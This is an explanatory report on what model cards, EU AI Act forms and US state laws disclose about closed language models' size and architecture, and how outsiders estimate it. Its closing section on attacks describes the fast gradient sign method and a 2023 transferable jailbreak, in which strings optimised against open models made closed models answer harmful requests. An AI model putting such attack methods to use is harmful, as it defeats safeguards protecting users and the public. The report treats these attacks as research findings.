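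At each step, Google writes that the newer model is "based on" the older one, which could mean that Google continued training the same weights, used the older model as a teacher for a new and smaller one, or reused the design with different dimensions. Gemini 3 Flash is presumably smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, since Google sells it as the faster and cheaper option. If so, the two can share a family of designs but not the same width and depth. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a news article, traces the same sequence of models but lists the parameter count and architectural details as undisclosed.

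The cards' knowledge cut-offs suggest that the later Flash models were trained from the same earlier weights. Google gives March 2026 as the cut-off for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but warns that in some subjects their knowledge may stop at January 2025, the cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro. A model trained from scratch in 2026 would probably not have this gap, so Google more likely took weights from the original Gemini 3 generation and trained them further on newer data. If so, the Flash models' width and depth may have stayed the same from one version to the next, because changing them usually means training a new model.

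If so, the Flash models show how poorly price and test scores track size. Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 per million input tokens and Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50. That increase would make the newer model look about nine times as large under Premoli and colleagues' 2026 fit. Google then halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026. Scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 65% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in about three months.

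Google's documents for its next generation are longer, but most of the extra length is about safety. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated in October 2026. Google also published *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The headings in its first 90 pages cover safeguards, biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. They include "Model Training", a short section in the chapter on mitigations, but none for architecture.

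### When one name covers several models

Some documents reveal how a product combines models, which matters to anyone trying to measure one of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and whether the user has asked the system to think hard. When users reach their limits, smaller versions of both models handle the remaining questions.

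ChatGPT's router picks a whole model for each message, unlike the router in an MoE layer. Someone who timed ChatGPT's answers without knowing this could have averaged the speeds of several models and attributed the result to a single model. API customers could avoid the problem by requesting a specific model.

According to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Any estimate of one model's architecture therefore applies to the other. But where Fable's safety classifiers activate, its scores resemble those of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus answers those requests, a test of Fable's recall of biology could measure Opus instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes two configurations of one model.

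Anthropic's model cards for the Claude 3 and Claude 4 families give no parameter count, width or depth. Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published something that developers of closed models normally keep to themselves. In a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>t</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position *t*, its loss over *n* tokens is

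$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t$$

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* was a partial precedent for the 2026 record. It included a graph of loss on OpenAI's internal code to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's result from much smaller models. But OpenAI scaled the training axis so that GPT-4 stood at 1, which hid the actual amount of compute. The 2026 record follows progress over several years. From its data, the evaluation organisation METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

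For all that it reveals about progress, the record doesn't reveal a model's size, because different combinations of size and training data give the same loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the following equation to several hundred dense models:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

By this equation, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens reaches a loss of about 1.94, and so does a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Better data or a better design would let an even smaller model reach the same loss.

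Nor can an outsider calibrate the record against open models, as Li did with obscure facts, because the test text is private.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic survey of developers' openness is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, the model's properties, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies with public information. Companies could supply information and contest their scores before publication.

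The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 the year before, but the researchers had since changed many of the indicators and some of the companies, so the fall does not measure how much less open any one company became.

Six of the 13 companies got no point for basic information about the model. To earn it, a company has to disclose all of the following:

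- the kinds of input the model accepts
- the kinds of output it produces
- its size
- its components
- its architecture

The size needs only one significant figure, so "500 billion parameters" would be enough. The architecture entry requires a description of how the parts fit together, which a company can provide without giving a width or depth.

Because the indicator is all or nothing, a developer that discloses some of a model's architecture can score zero, the same as one that discloses nothing. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the inputs, the outputs and the general design, but would still fail because it gives no parameter count. Conversely, a company could pass by describing an MoE model with 2 trillion total parameters and leaving out the active count. The index is a good guide to which companies publish a size, but a rougher one to how much a reader can learn about a particular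 design.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document more than most of them publish. Annex XI lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must document for regulators, including "the architecture and number of parameters", the design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the computation, time and energy used in training. Annex XII lists what the developer must give companies that build the model into their own products, which also includes the architecture and number of parameters.

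The Model Documentation Form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies how detailed a description of the architecture has to be, which the EU AI Act does not. For each item, the form states what to enter and who may see it. The code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use the form to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

| Item | What the developer enters | EU AI Office | Companies that build on the model |
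|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A general description, about 20 words | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications | Main design choices and reasons, about 100 words | Yes | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Types and maximum sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Total size | Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, about 400 words | Yes | No |
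| Training compute | Number of operations | Two significant figures | No |

The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example of an acceptable answer to the first item. Excluding citations, Google's opening sentence about the architecture of Gemini 3 Pro is also about 20 words long, so Google already publishes as much as this item requires, and the form's main addition is the number of parameters.

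The eight ranges for total size start at 1 million parameters and are divided at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion. They distinguish small models fairly well, but the top range has no upper limit. It includes both Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and would also include a model with 10 trillion.

The form has no separate items for active parameters, width, depth or the number of experts. A developer could give all four in the 100 words on design specifications, or it could use that space to explain in general terms why it chose a mixture of experts. The Act lets the European Commission request any further information it needs to check compliance.

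### Who sees the forms, and when

Developers keep the completed form up to date and need to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, only when the office requests it. National authorities can obtain information through the AI Office when they need it for their own supervision. Signatories to the code have also committed to giving companies that build on a model the parts of the form meant for those companies.

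Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories send the AI Office a report at release on each model that poses systemic risk, including a high-level description of its architecture. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times the estimate for Kimi K2.

None of this reaches the public. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form. The Act does give developers one incentive to publish. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its architecture, doesn't have to prepare the documentation in either annex unless the model poses systemic risk.

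OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI must still give regulators the information listed in the annexes, but they can use a format other than the code's.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. This extension covers GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off.

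### The public summary of training data

Among the documents the AI Act requires, developers must publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. The template has no item for parameters or layers. Developers tick broad ranges for the amount of data instead of giving exact figures. In the summaries for Gemini and Gemma 4, for example, the ranges for video are less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours.

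Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for both Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, and Gemma 4, an open one. Much of the wording in its summaries for Gemini and Gemma is also identical, although the number of layers is public only for Gemma 4.

### California and New York

American state laws on frontier models do not require developers to disclose architecture. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, requires a general description of training data.

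New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reporting. A developer can comply with all three laws without publishing a parameter count or even stating that its model is a transformer.

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A developer that acknowledges a model falls under this definition discloses a minimum for the model's training compute, but not how that compute was divided between a larger model and more training data.

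## How much the documents add to what outsiders can infer

A leading closed model's system card adds almost nothing to the best outside estimates of the model's size, width and depth. It adds much more about how the developer trained and tested the model, which outsiders mostly can't infer. Some of the most useful documents for estimating a closed model's architecture describe other models.

### Counting information in bits

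One way to measure what a document adds is by how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty, or entropy. For a property *X*, such as the parameter count, the information added is

$$I = H(X \mid \text{outside estimate}) - H(X \mid \text{outside estimate and document})$$

This section measures in bits how much a document adds to what outsiders can infer. Someone deciding between two equally likely possibilities has one bit of uncertainty, so a document that settles the question adds one bit.

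Take GPT-5.5, which Li estimates at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly a factor of three either way. Errors in size are easiest to handle as ratios, so we can measure them in doublings and assume that the logarithm of the size follows a normal distribution. A factor of three is log₂ 3, or 1.585 doublings. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation σ is 1.585 / 1.645 = 0.96 doublings. The entropy is

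$$H = \log_2\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) = \log_2(0.96 \times 4.13) \approx 2.0 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 has between 4 and 8 trillion parameters. That range is one doubling wide. If every point in it is equally likely on the logarithmic scale, the remaining entropy is log₂ 1 = 0, so the announcement adds about 2 bits. A figure good to 5% either way leaves a range of only log₂(1.05/0.95) = 0.144 doublings. Its entropy is log₂ 0.144, or −2.8 bits, so the figure adds about 4.8 bits. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, but only the difference matters here.)

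| What OpenAI might publish about GPT-5.5 | Remaining range | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 1 trillion" | No upper limit | 0.06 |
| "Between 4 and 8 trillion" | One doubling | 2.0 |
| "5 trillion" | 4.5 to 5.5 trillion | 3.8 |
| A figure good to 5% | 0.14 doublings | 4.8 |
| "4.7 trillion" | 4.65 to 4.75 trillion | 7.0 |

These numbers depend on the range the reader starts with. If that range were the factor of 5.7 that came from correcting Li's first scoring, every row but the first would be worth about 0.7 bits more. The factor of three may be too narrow for GPT-5.5, because Li warns that estimates above about a trillion parameters rest on only two open models.

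The calculation also assumes that the document is true and refers to the same quantity as the estimate. A developer that gave the active parameter count without labeling it would mislead a reader who had estimated the total. Even a small chance that a statement is false greatly reduces the information it adds. If a reader thinks two answers are equally likely, a one in ten chance of error reduces it from one bit to 0.53 bits.

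The drop in entropy measures how much precision a document adds, not whether the document corrects a mistake. Suppose a reader trusted Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion parameters, to within a factor of three. An official figure accurate to within 5% would add 4.8 bits whether it was 9.7 trillion or 1.5 trillion, although the lower figure would show that the estimate was badly wrong. Relative entropy accounts for how unlikely the figure seemed beforehand, and gives about 4 bits for 9.7 trillion and nearly 10 for 1.5 trillion. The drop in entropy is still the better measure for comparing documents before anyone knows what they will contain.

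### Why the European size ranges add so little

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* gives companies that build on a model only a range for its parameter count, and the top range covers everything above 1 trillion. A reader who starts from Li's estimate already gives GPT-5.5 a 99% chance of being in that range, so learning the range would add less than a tenth of a bit of information on average. The EU AI Office can request the count to two significant figures, which would add about 7 bits if the count were 4.7 trillion.

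The ranges add more information when a model's estimated size is near a boundary. Li estimates that GPT-5.4 has 1.1 trillion parameters, so the ranges on both sides of 1 trillion are plausible, and the developer's choice would add about 1.4 bits on average. For GPT-5.5, the form could add about 1.8 bits if it divided the top range at 2, 5 and 10 trillion. These ranges would still be too wide to reveal the exact size.

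Even a vague remark can add more information than the top range. Google disclosed that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. For someone who had thought PaLM 2 equally likely to be larger or smaller than that, the disclosure would have ruled out half the probability and so added one bit.

### Property by property

The table compares the best methods for inferring architecture from outside with the public documents for leading closed models, mainly those for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models. The error figures come from tests on open models, except the one for the estimate based on speed and price.

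| Property | Best outside method and its error | What the documents give | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Obscure facts: a factor of three either way | Nothing | None |
| Active parameters | Speed and price: a factor of two or more | Nothing | None |
| Width | Single logprobs: about 40% on larger models, and unusable where the API returns no logprobs | Nothing | None |
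| Depth | Response times: 25–53%, no better than a guess | Nothing | None |
| Dense or mixture of experts | No reliable method | Mixture of experts for Gemini 3 Pro | About half a bit |
| Number of experts, type of attention | No tested method | Nothing | None |
| Context length | Sending longer prompts until the server refuses: nearly exact | An exact figure | Almost none |
| Knowledge cut-off | Questions about dated events: approximate | A month, for some models | A little |
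| Whether two products share weights | Comparing wrong answers: good for close relatives | Confirmation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to one bit |
| Training stages and data sources | No general method | Broad descriptions | Substantial, but hard to count |
| Internal tests and safeguards | Repeating some tests through the API | Detailed results | Most of what outsiders know |

The half bit for Gemini 3 Pro assumes that the reader was already 90% sure it was a mixture of experts, a reasonable guess given how many of the largest open models are. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

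$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9. A reader who had thought the two designs equally likely would gain a full bit.

The rows can't be added up, because the properties are related. Suppose a reader thought that a model's width could be any of the 97 multiples of 128 from 4,096 to 16,384. An exact figure would then add 6.6 bits. But if the reader already knew the active parameter count, the widest and narrowest options would look unlikely, and the same figure would add less.

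### What is documented and what is inferable

Outsiders can partly infer the network dimensions of leading closed models and the relationship between successive versions, but neither is documented. Li measured how often each GPT-5 release gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions as the release before it. The overlap was below 10% for every consecutive pair from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which Li interprets as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model each time instead of adjusting the same weights. The same comparison might help clarify what Google means when it says each new Gemini Flash model is "based on" an older one, but nobody appears to have published one.

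Developers publish context lengths and knowledge cut-offs, but outsiders can mostly infer both by testing, and customers would soon notice if the published figures were badly wrong. Publishing them saves people the testing but adds little new information.

Developers at least partly document their training methods, data sources, internal tests and safeguards, which outsiders mostly cannot infer. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts 36 pages on tests for severe risks, 29 on an alignment assessment and about 10 on other safety tests in the 122-page system card for two Claude 4 models. An outsider can ask a model dangerous questions through the API, but cannot see how it behaved before Anthropic added its safeguards, or how an earlier version behaved during training.

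Readers often have to take published results on trust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. According to Simula, similar practices are common across the industry. The documents therefore add the most information where outsiders are least able to check it, so their value depends heavily on the developer's honesty and care.

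Other properties are neither documented nor inferable with any confidence, including the number of experts, the type of attention, the number of training tokens and the share of each kind of data. Even rough information about these from the developer would add a lot. A count of training tokens would be especially useful, because anyone with an estimate of the active parameters could then estimate the training compute.

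### Existing studies count topics, not information

There seems to be no published study that measures, in bits or any other way, how much system cards add to what readers already know. Researchers have instead scored how complete the documents are, and completeness can be a poor guide to how much they add.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assesses 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers mostly share models for download. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its answers. Anyone who can download a model can read its architecture from the files, so the card's description may be convenient but gives that reader no new information about the model's dimensions.

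*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 entries for models with downloadable weights, using 24 yes-or-no criteria for how developers describe pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. From one release to the next, there were 28 cases in which developers met a criterion they had previously missed and 38 in which they stopped meeting one. Some of these changes cancelled out in the total scores. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two fully open models, both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3 had gained three criteria and lost three others, including the one for compute used in the final training run.

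In their results, readers could inspect the architecture of all 41 entries, but only two entries met the criterion for final training compute and only three met the one for the mix of subjects in the training data. Some reports gave partial figures that didn't fully meet the criteria. Documents about an open-weight model are therefore useful mainly for details of its training, which the weights leave out.

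*ES-Trace* (2026), a study of code-writing models, comes closest to measuring how much information documents add. It scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data governance and labour, and measured how much more readers could learn by following the cards' references to other documents. The cards' average score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the scores were zero. A similar before-and-after comparison would work for architecture, starting with outside estimates instead of a model card. Researchers would ask readers for a probability range before and after reading the documents, then calculate the drop in entropy.

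### One row of the GPT-3 table

So far, the documents and the outside estimates have mostly been alternatives. Outsiders can also learn more from both together than from either alone, as OpenAI's early API models show.

Carlini and colleagues measured ada's width as 1,024. An outsider can infer little about a model's size from its width alone. The GPT-3 paper listed eight versions of the model but didn't identify the one OpenAI was selling as ada. If all eight were equally likely, a reader of the paper had 3 bits of uncertainty about which one was ada.

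Each of the eight versions in the table has a different width, so measuring a width of 1,024 removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about which version it is. The table also lists that version's 24 layers, 16 attention heads and 350 million parameters, which the measurement could not have revealed.

This works only if ada is one of the models in the table. That is likely, because Gao's comparison of test scores had already pointed to the same row. The argument is weaker for babbage-002. Its width of 1,536 matches the table's row for the version with 760 million parameters, but OpenAI released babbage-002 three years after the GPT-3 paper and could have chosen a different depth.

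A system card can extend an outside estimate in the same way. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, so the estimate applies to both models. Without an estimate for one of them, the disclosure would not help a reader infer the size of either.

### Calibrating estimates with open models

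The statistical methods for closed models all rely on open models whose dimensions are known, such as Li's 93 calibration models and the reference models that Ellis and colleagues timed. Documents about open models therefore add information about closed ones. Only two of Li's models have more than about a trillion parameters, so a new open model with 5 trillion would probably improve the estimate for GPT-5.5 more than OpenAI's system card does, by showing whether the line through the smaller models continues at that size. The benefit would be smaller if OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on very different data or taught it to decline more questions.

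### What a regulator could calculate from the European form

Officials with access to the full European form could combine its entries in a similar way. The *Model Documentation Form* doesn't ask for active parameters, but it does ask how much computation the model uses on a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so

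$$N_{\text{active}} \approx \frac{C_{\text{task}}}{2T}$$

where *C*<sub>task</sub> is the computation and *T* the number of tokens. Kimi K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters, would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate 100,000 tokens. An official who saw that figure could divide it by 200,000 and recover the active count. The result would be somewhat too high for long texts, because attention adds further work.

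The training entries give a second way to estimate the active parameters. The AI Office can ask for the training compute and the amount of training data, each to two significant figures, but companies that build on the model see neither. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives the estimate, as long as the developer counts data in tokens and most of the compute went into pretraining. If the two estimates disagreed, officials could ask why.

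### Checking which model an API serves

Outside measurements can also test whether a document is true, including whether a company is running the model it names. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. They can cut costs by secretly using a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation). If they use a smaller model, the published dimensions don't describe the model the customer is using.

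An auditor can run the genuine open-weight model and compare its answers with the API's. Model Equality Testing, a method that a team led by Irena Gao introduced in 2024, treats this as a comparison of two samples. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the genuine model, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the API, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. For example, suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 70% of the genuine model's answers and 50% of the API's are "yes", two genuine answers match with probability 0.58, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a genuine answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two percentages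 were equal.

Samples differ a little by chance, so the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. According to Li, Gao's team used only about ten samples per prompt and found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's original weights.

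The providers of those 11 services were not necessarily cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two copies of the same model could give quite different results because their serving software differed, even when one came from a reputable provider. The test also missed real substitutions. It detected quantised versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms. When a provider replaced only a fifth of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5% even for larger models.

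A dishonest provider might also recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses ordinary prompts and needs only one API answer to each. For each prompt, the auditor generates a set of answers with the genuine model, scores them along with the API's answer, and finds where the API's answer ranks. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so they probably differ if the API's answers cluster at one end of the ranking.

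*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid false alarms caused by harmless differences in software. It first estimates the API's temperature, then counts the answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to give. The auditor sets the alarm threshold using a range of legitimate settings and serving software, so an API fails only if it gives more of these answers than any legitimate configuration would explain.

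These audits need a trustworthy reference copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models. They can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's own API, or collect a model's answers over time to see whether it has changed. The European form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of its files or the address of the official service, but only regulators receive that entry, not the companies that buy access.

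### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A single name can reveal a model's entire architecture. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding software, launched Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the requests. One request contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

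Cursor confirmed the finding the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot AI said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and gives its size as 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active.

For anyone who had seen only the launch announcement, the identifier was far more informative than any of the estimates in the table of properties. Because Moonshot AI had published the weights, it led to the total and active parameter counts, the depth, the width and the number of experts. Fynn didn't have to analyse any answers or response times. The method depended on an oversight, since Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its earlier model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

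An outsider might have found the connection from Composer 2's answers instead. Li reports that a tool called LLMmap can identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 known model versions is behind an API. Identifying one of 42 equally likely candidates provides only 5.4 bits of information, but if the match is an open-weight model, its files provide the rest of the design. Composer 2 might have been harder to recognise, because Cursor's own training used about three quarters of the total compute and could have changed the model's answers considerably.

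Cursor's report still adds information that the name could not. Cursor describes further training on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. It also discloses that it changed the design by training extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, so that it could serve the model faster with speculative decoding. Someone who estimated Composer 2's size from its speed without knowing this could have guessed too low.

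The successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which lists the additional training data as undisclosed. The European form requires a developer that has modified or fine-tuned an existing general-purpose model to name the original, and both regulators and the companies that build on the new model can see the answer. If the original is open-weight, those companies can learn nearly the whole architecture from this answer, while from the size range on the same form they may learn only that the model has more than a trillion parameters.

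## Whether keeping architecture secret protects anything

Secrecy probably stops competitors from copying new design ideas. There is much less evidence that hiding a language model's width, depth or parameter count protects it from either competitors or attackers. The argument for secrecy has three premises:

1. A model's architecture is valuable to competitors.
2. Competitors can't easily learn it some other way.
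3. Attackers who know the architecture can do more damage.

### What a competitor would gain

Suppose OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 has 5 trillion parameters. A competitor could work out that the weights take up about 5 TB at one byte each, enough to fill 63 H100 GPUs. If it also knew how many parameters are active for each token, it could estimate what OpenAI spends on each answer and how far OpenAI could afford to cut its prices. It would also learn that OpenAI had thought such a large model worth building, which might save the competitor some experiments.

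This is useful, but the competitor still couldn't build GPT-5.5, because it would lack the training data and methods. It also doesn't need OpenAI's dimensions to get a design that works at that scale, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published designs with more than a trillion parameters. Cursor started Composer 2 from one of these designs and its trained weights, and Cursor's own training still accounted for about three quarters of the total compute.

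New mechanisms are probably more useful to a competitor than dimensions are. Google attributes part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement to architectural developments it doesn't name, and a competitor that learned about them could try them in its next model. So the first premise holds for some parts of an architecture. But the methods for estimating architecture from outside recover width, depth and size, and nobody has tested a way to identify a closed model's type of attention. A developer could therefore publish its parameter counts without revealing its most valuable ideas.

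### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A developer's redactions suggest what it considers valuable. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

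METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

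Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors could learn a lot from how its training is going. The episode is less informative about architecture, because METR's description doesn't mention widths, layers or parameter counts. That description may be incomplete, though, and the public can't see what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's judgment also doesn't prove that the information was valuable, since a company loses little by redacting too much.

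### How competitors could learn it anyway

Secrecy works against people who can only query a model. The best outside estimates of a leading model's size are accurate only to within about a factor of three, and estimates of its depth have been no better than guesses.

Competitors can also learn about an architecture by hiring each other's staff. An engineer who changes jobs can easily remember a layer count. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that fierce competition for engineers is one reason AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits, but such suits can be hard to win. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,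 Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

The ruling covered only xAI's allegations, and an employee who hands over documents would be in a much weaker legal position. Still, the leading developers probably know more about one another's architectures than the public does. If so, secrecy mostly keeps the information from customers and independent researchers.

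### Attacks on image classifiers

The best evidence that architecture helps attackers comes from adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer, such as a road sign with stickers that a car's vision system misreads. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes will do the most harm. Without them, the attacker can train a stand-in model, design the changes against that, and hope that they also fool the target. One simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image *x* with correct label *y* to

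$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right)$$

where ℒ is the stand-in's error and ε limits the change to each pixel. Every pixel moves a small step in whichever direction increases the error.

Oh and colleagues, who trained a network to predict a model's design from its outputs, also tested whether the prediction would help an attacker. They attacked image classifiers from five design families, using a different method from the one above.

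| What the attacker knew | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Neither the family nor the weights | 82.2% |
| The family, as predicted from outputs | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact model, including its weights | 100% |

Knowing the family added four percentage points, and having the weights as well added nearly 14 more. The classifiers also got about 30% of unaltered images wrong. The benefit of knowing the family varied a lot. Compared with a mixture of families, stand-ins from the right family raised the rate by 12 points for ResNets and 10 for DenseNets. They lowered it by six for SqueezeNets, probably because that family had only two members, which left the attacker with a single stand-in.

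Xiao and colleagues found a larger effect with ModelSpy, the system that reads a network's design from a GPU's radio emissions. They attacked five networks on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the fast gradient sign method. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the five networks.

| Stand-in model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of several designs | 31% | 39% |
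| ResNet-34, whatever the target | 37% | 45% |
| The design that ModelSpy recovered | 54% | 59% |
| The target's exact design | 56% | 60% |

Xiao and colleagues compare ModelSpy with the combination and report gains of about 23 and 20 percentage points. That comparison overstates ModelSpy's advantage, because an attacker who always used ResNet-34 would have done better than the combination. Compared with that attacker, ModelSpy's gains are still substantial, at about 18 and 14 points.

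Most of the benefit came from getting the general type of network right. When the target was a vision transformer, a stand-in of the same type succeeded 59% of the time on CIFAR-10, while none of the other designs got above 20%. The number of layers mattered much less. Using ResNet-34 as a stand-in for the much deeper ResNet-101, or the other way round, lowered the success rate by only two to eight points.

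### Why language models are different

Neither experiment included a language model, and the effect is probably smaller for those. Attackers already know that nearly every leading language model is a transformer. The details developers keep secret are mostly dimensions such as depth, and knowing the depth helped little in attacking ResNets.

Many attacks on chatbots also don't need a stand-in, because an attacker can write a prompt in ordinary language, read the answer and try again. Attackers who do use one can download an open-weight model. In 2023, a team led by Andy Zou optimised strings of text against open-weight models and found that the same strings often made closed models, including GPT-3.5, answer harmful requests, even though the team didn't know the closed models' dimensions.

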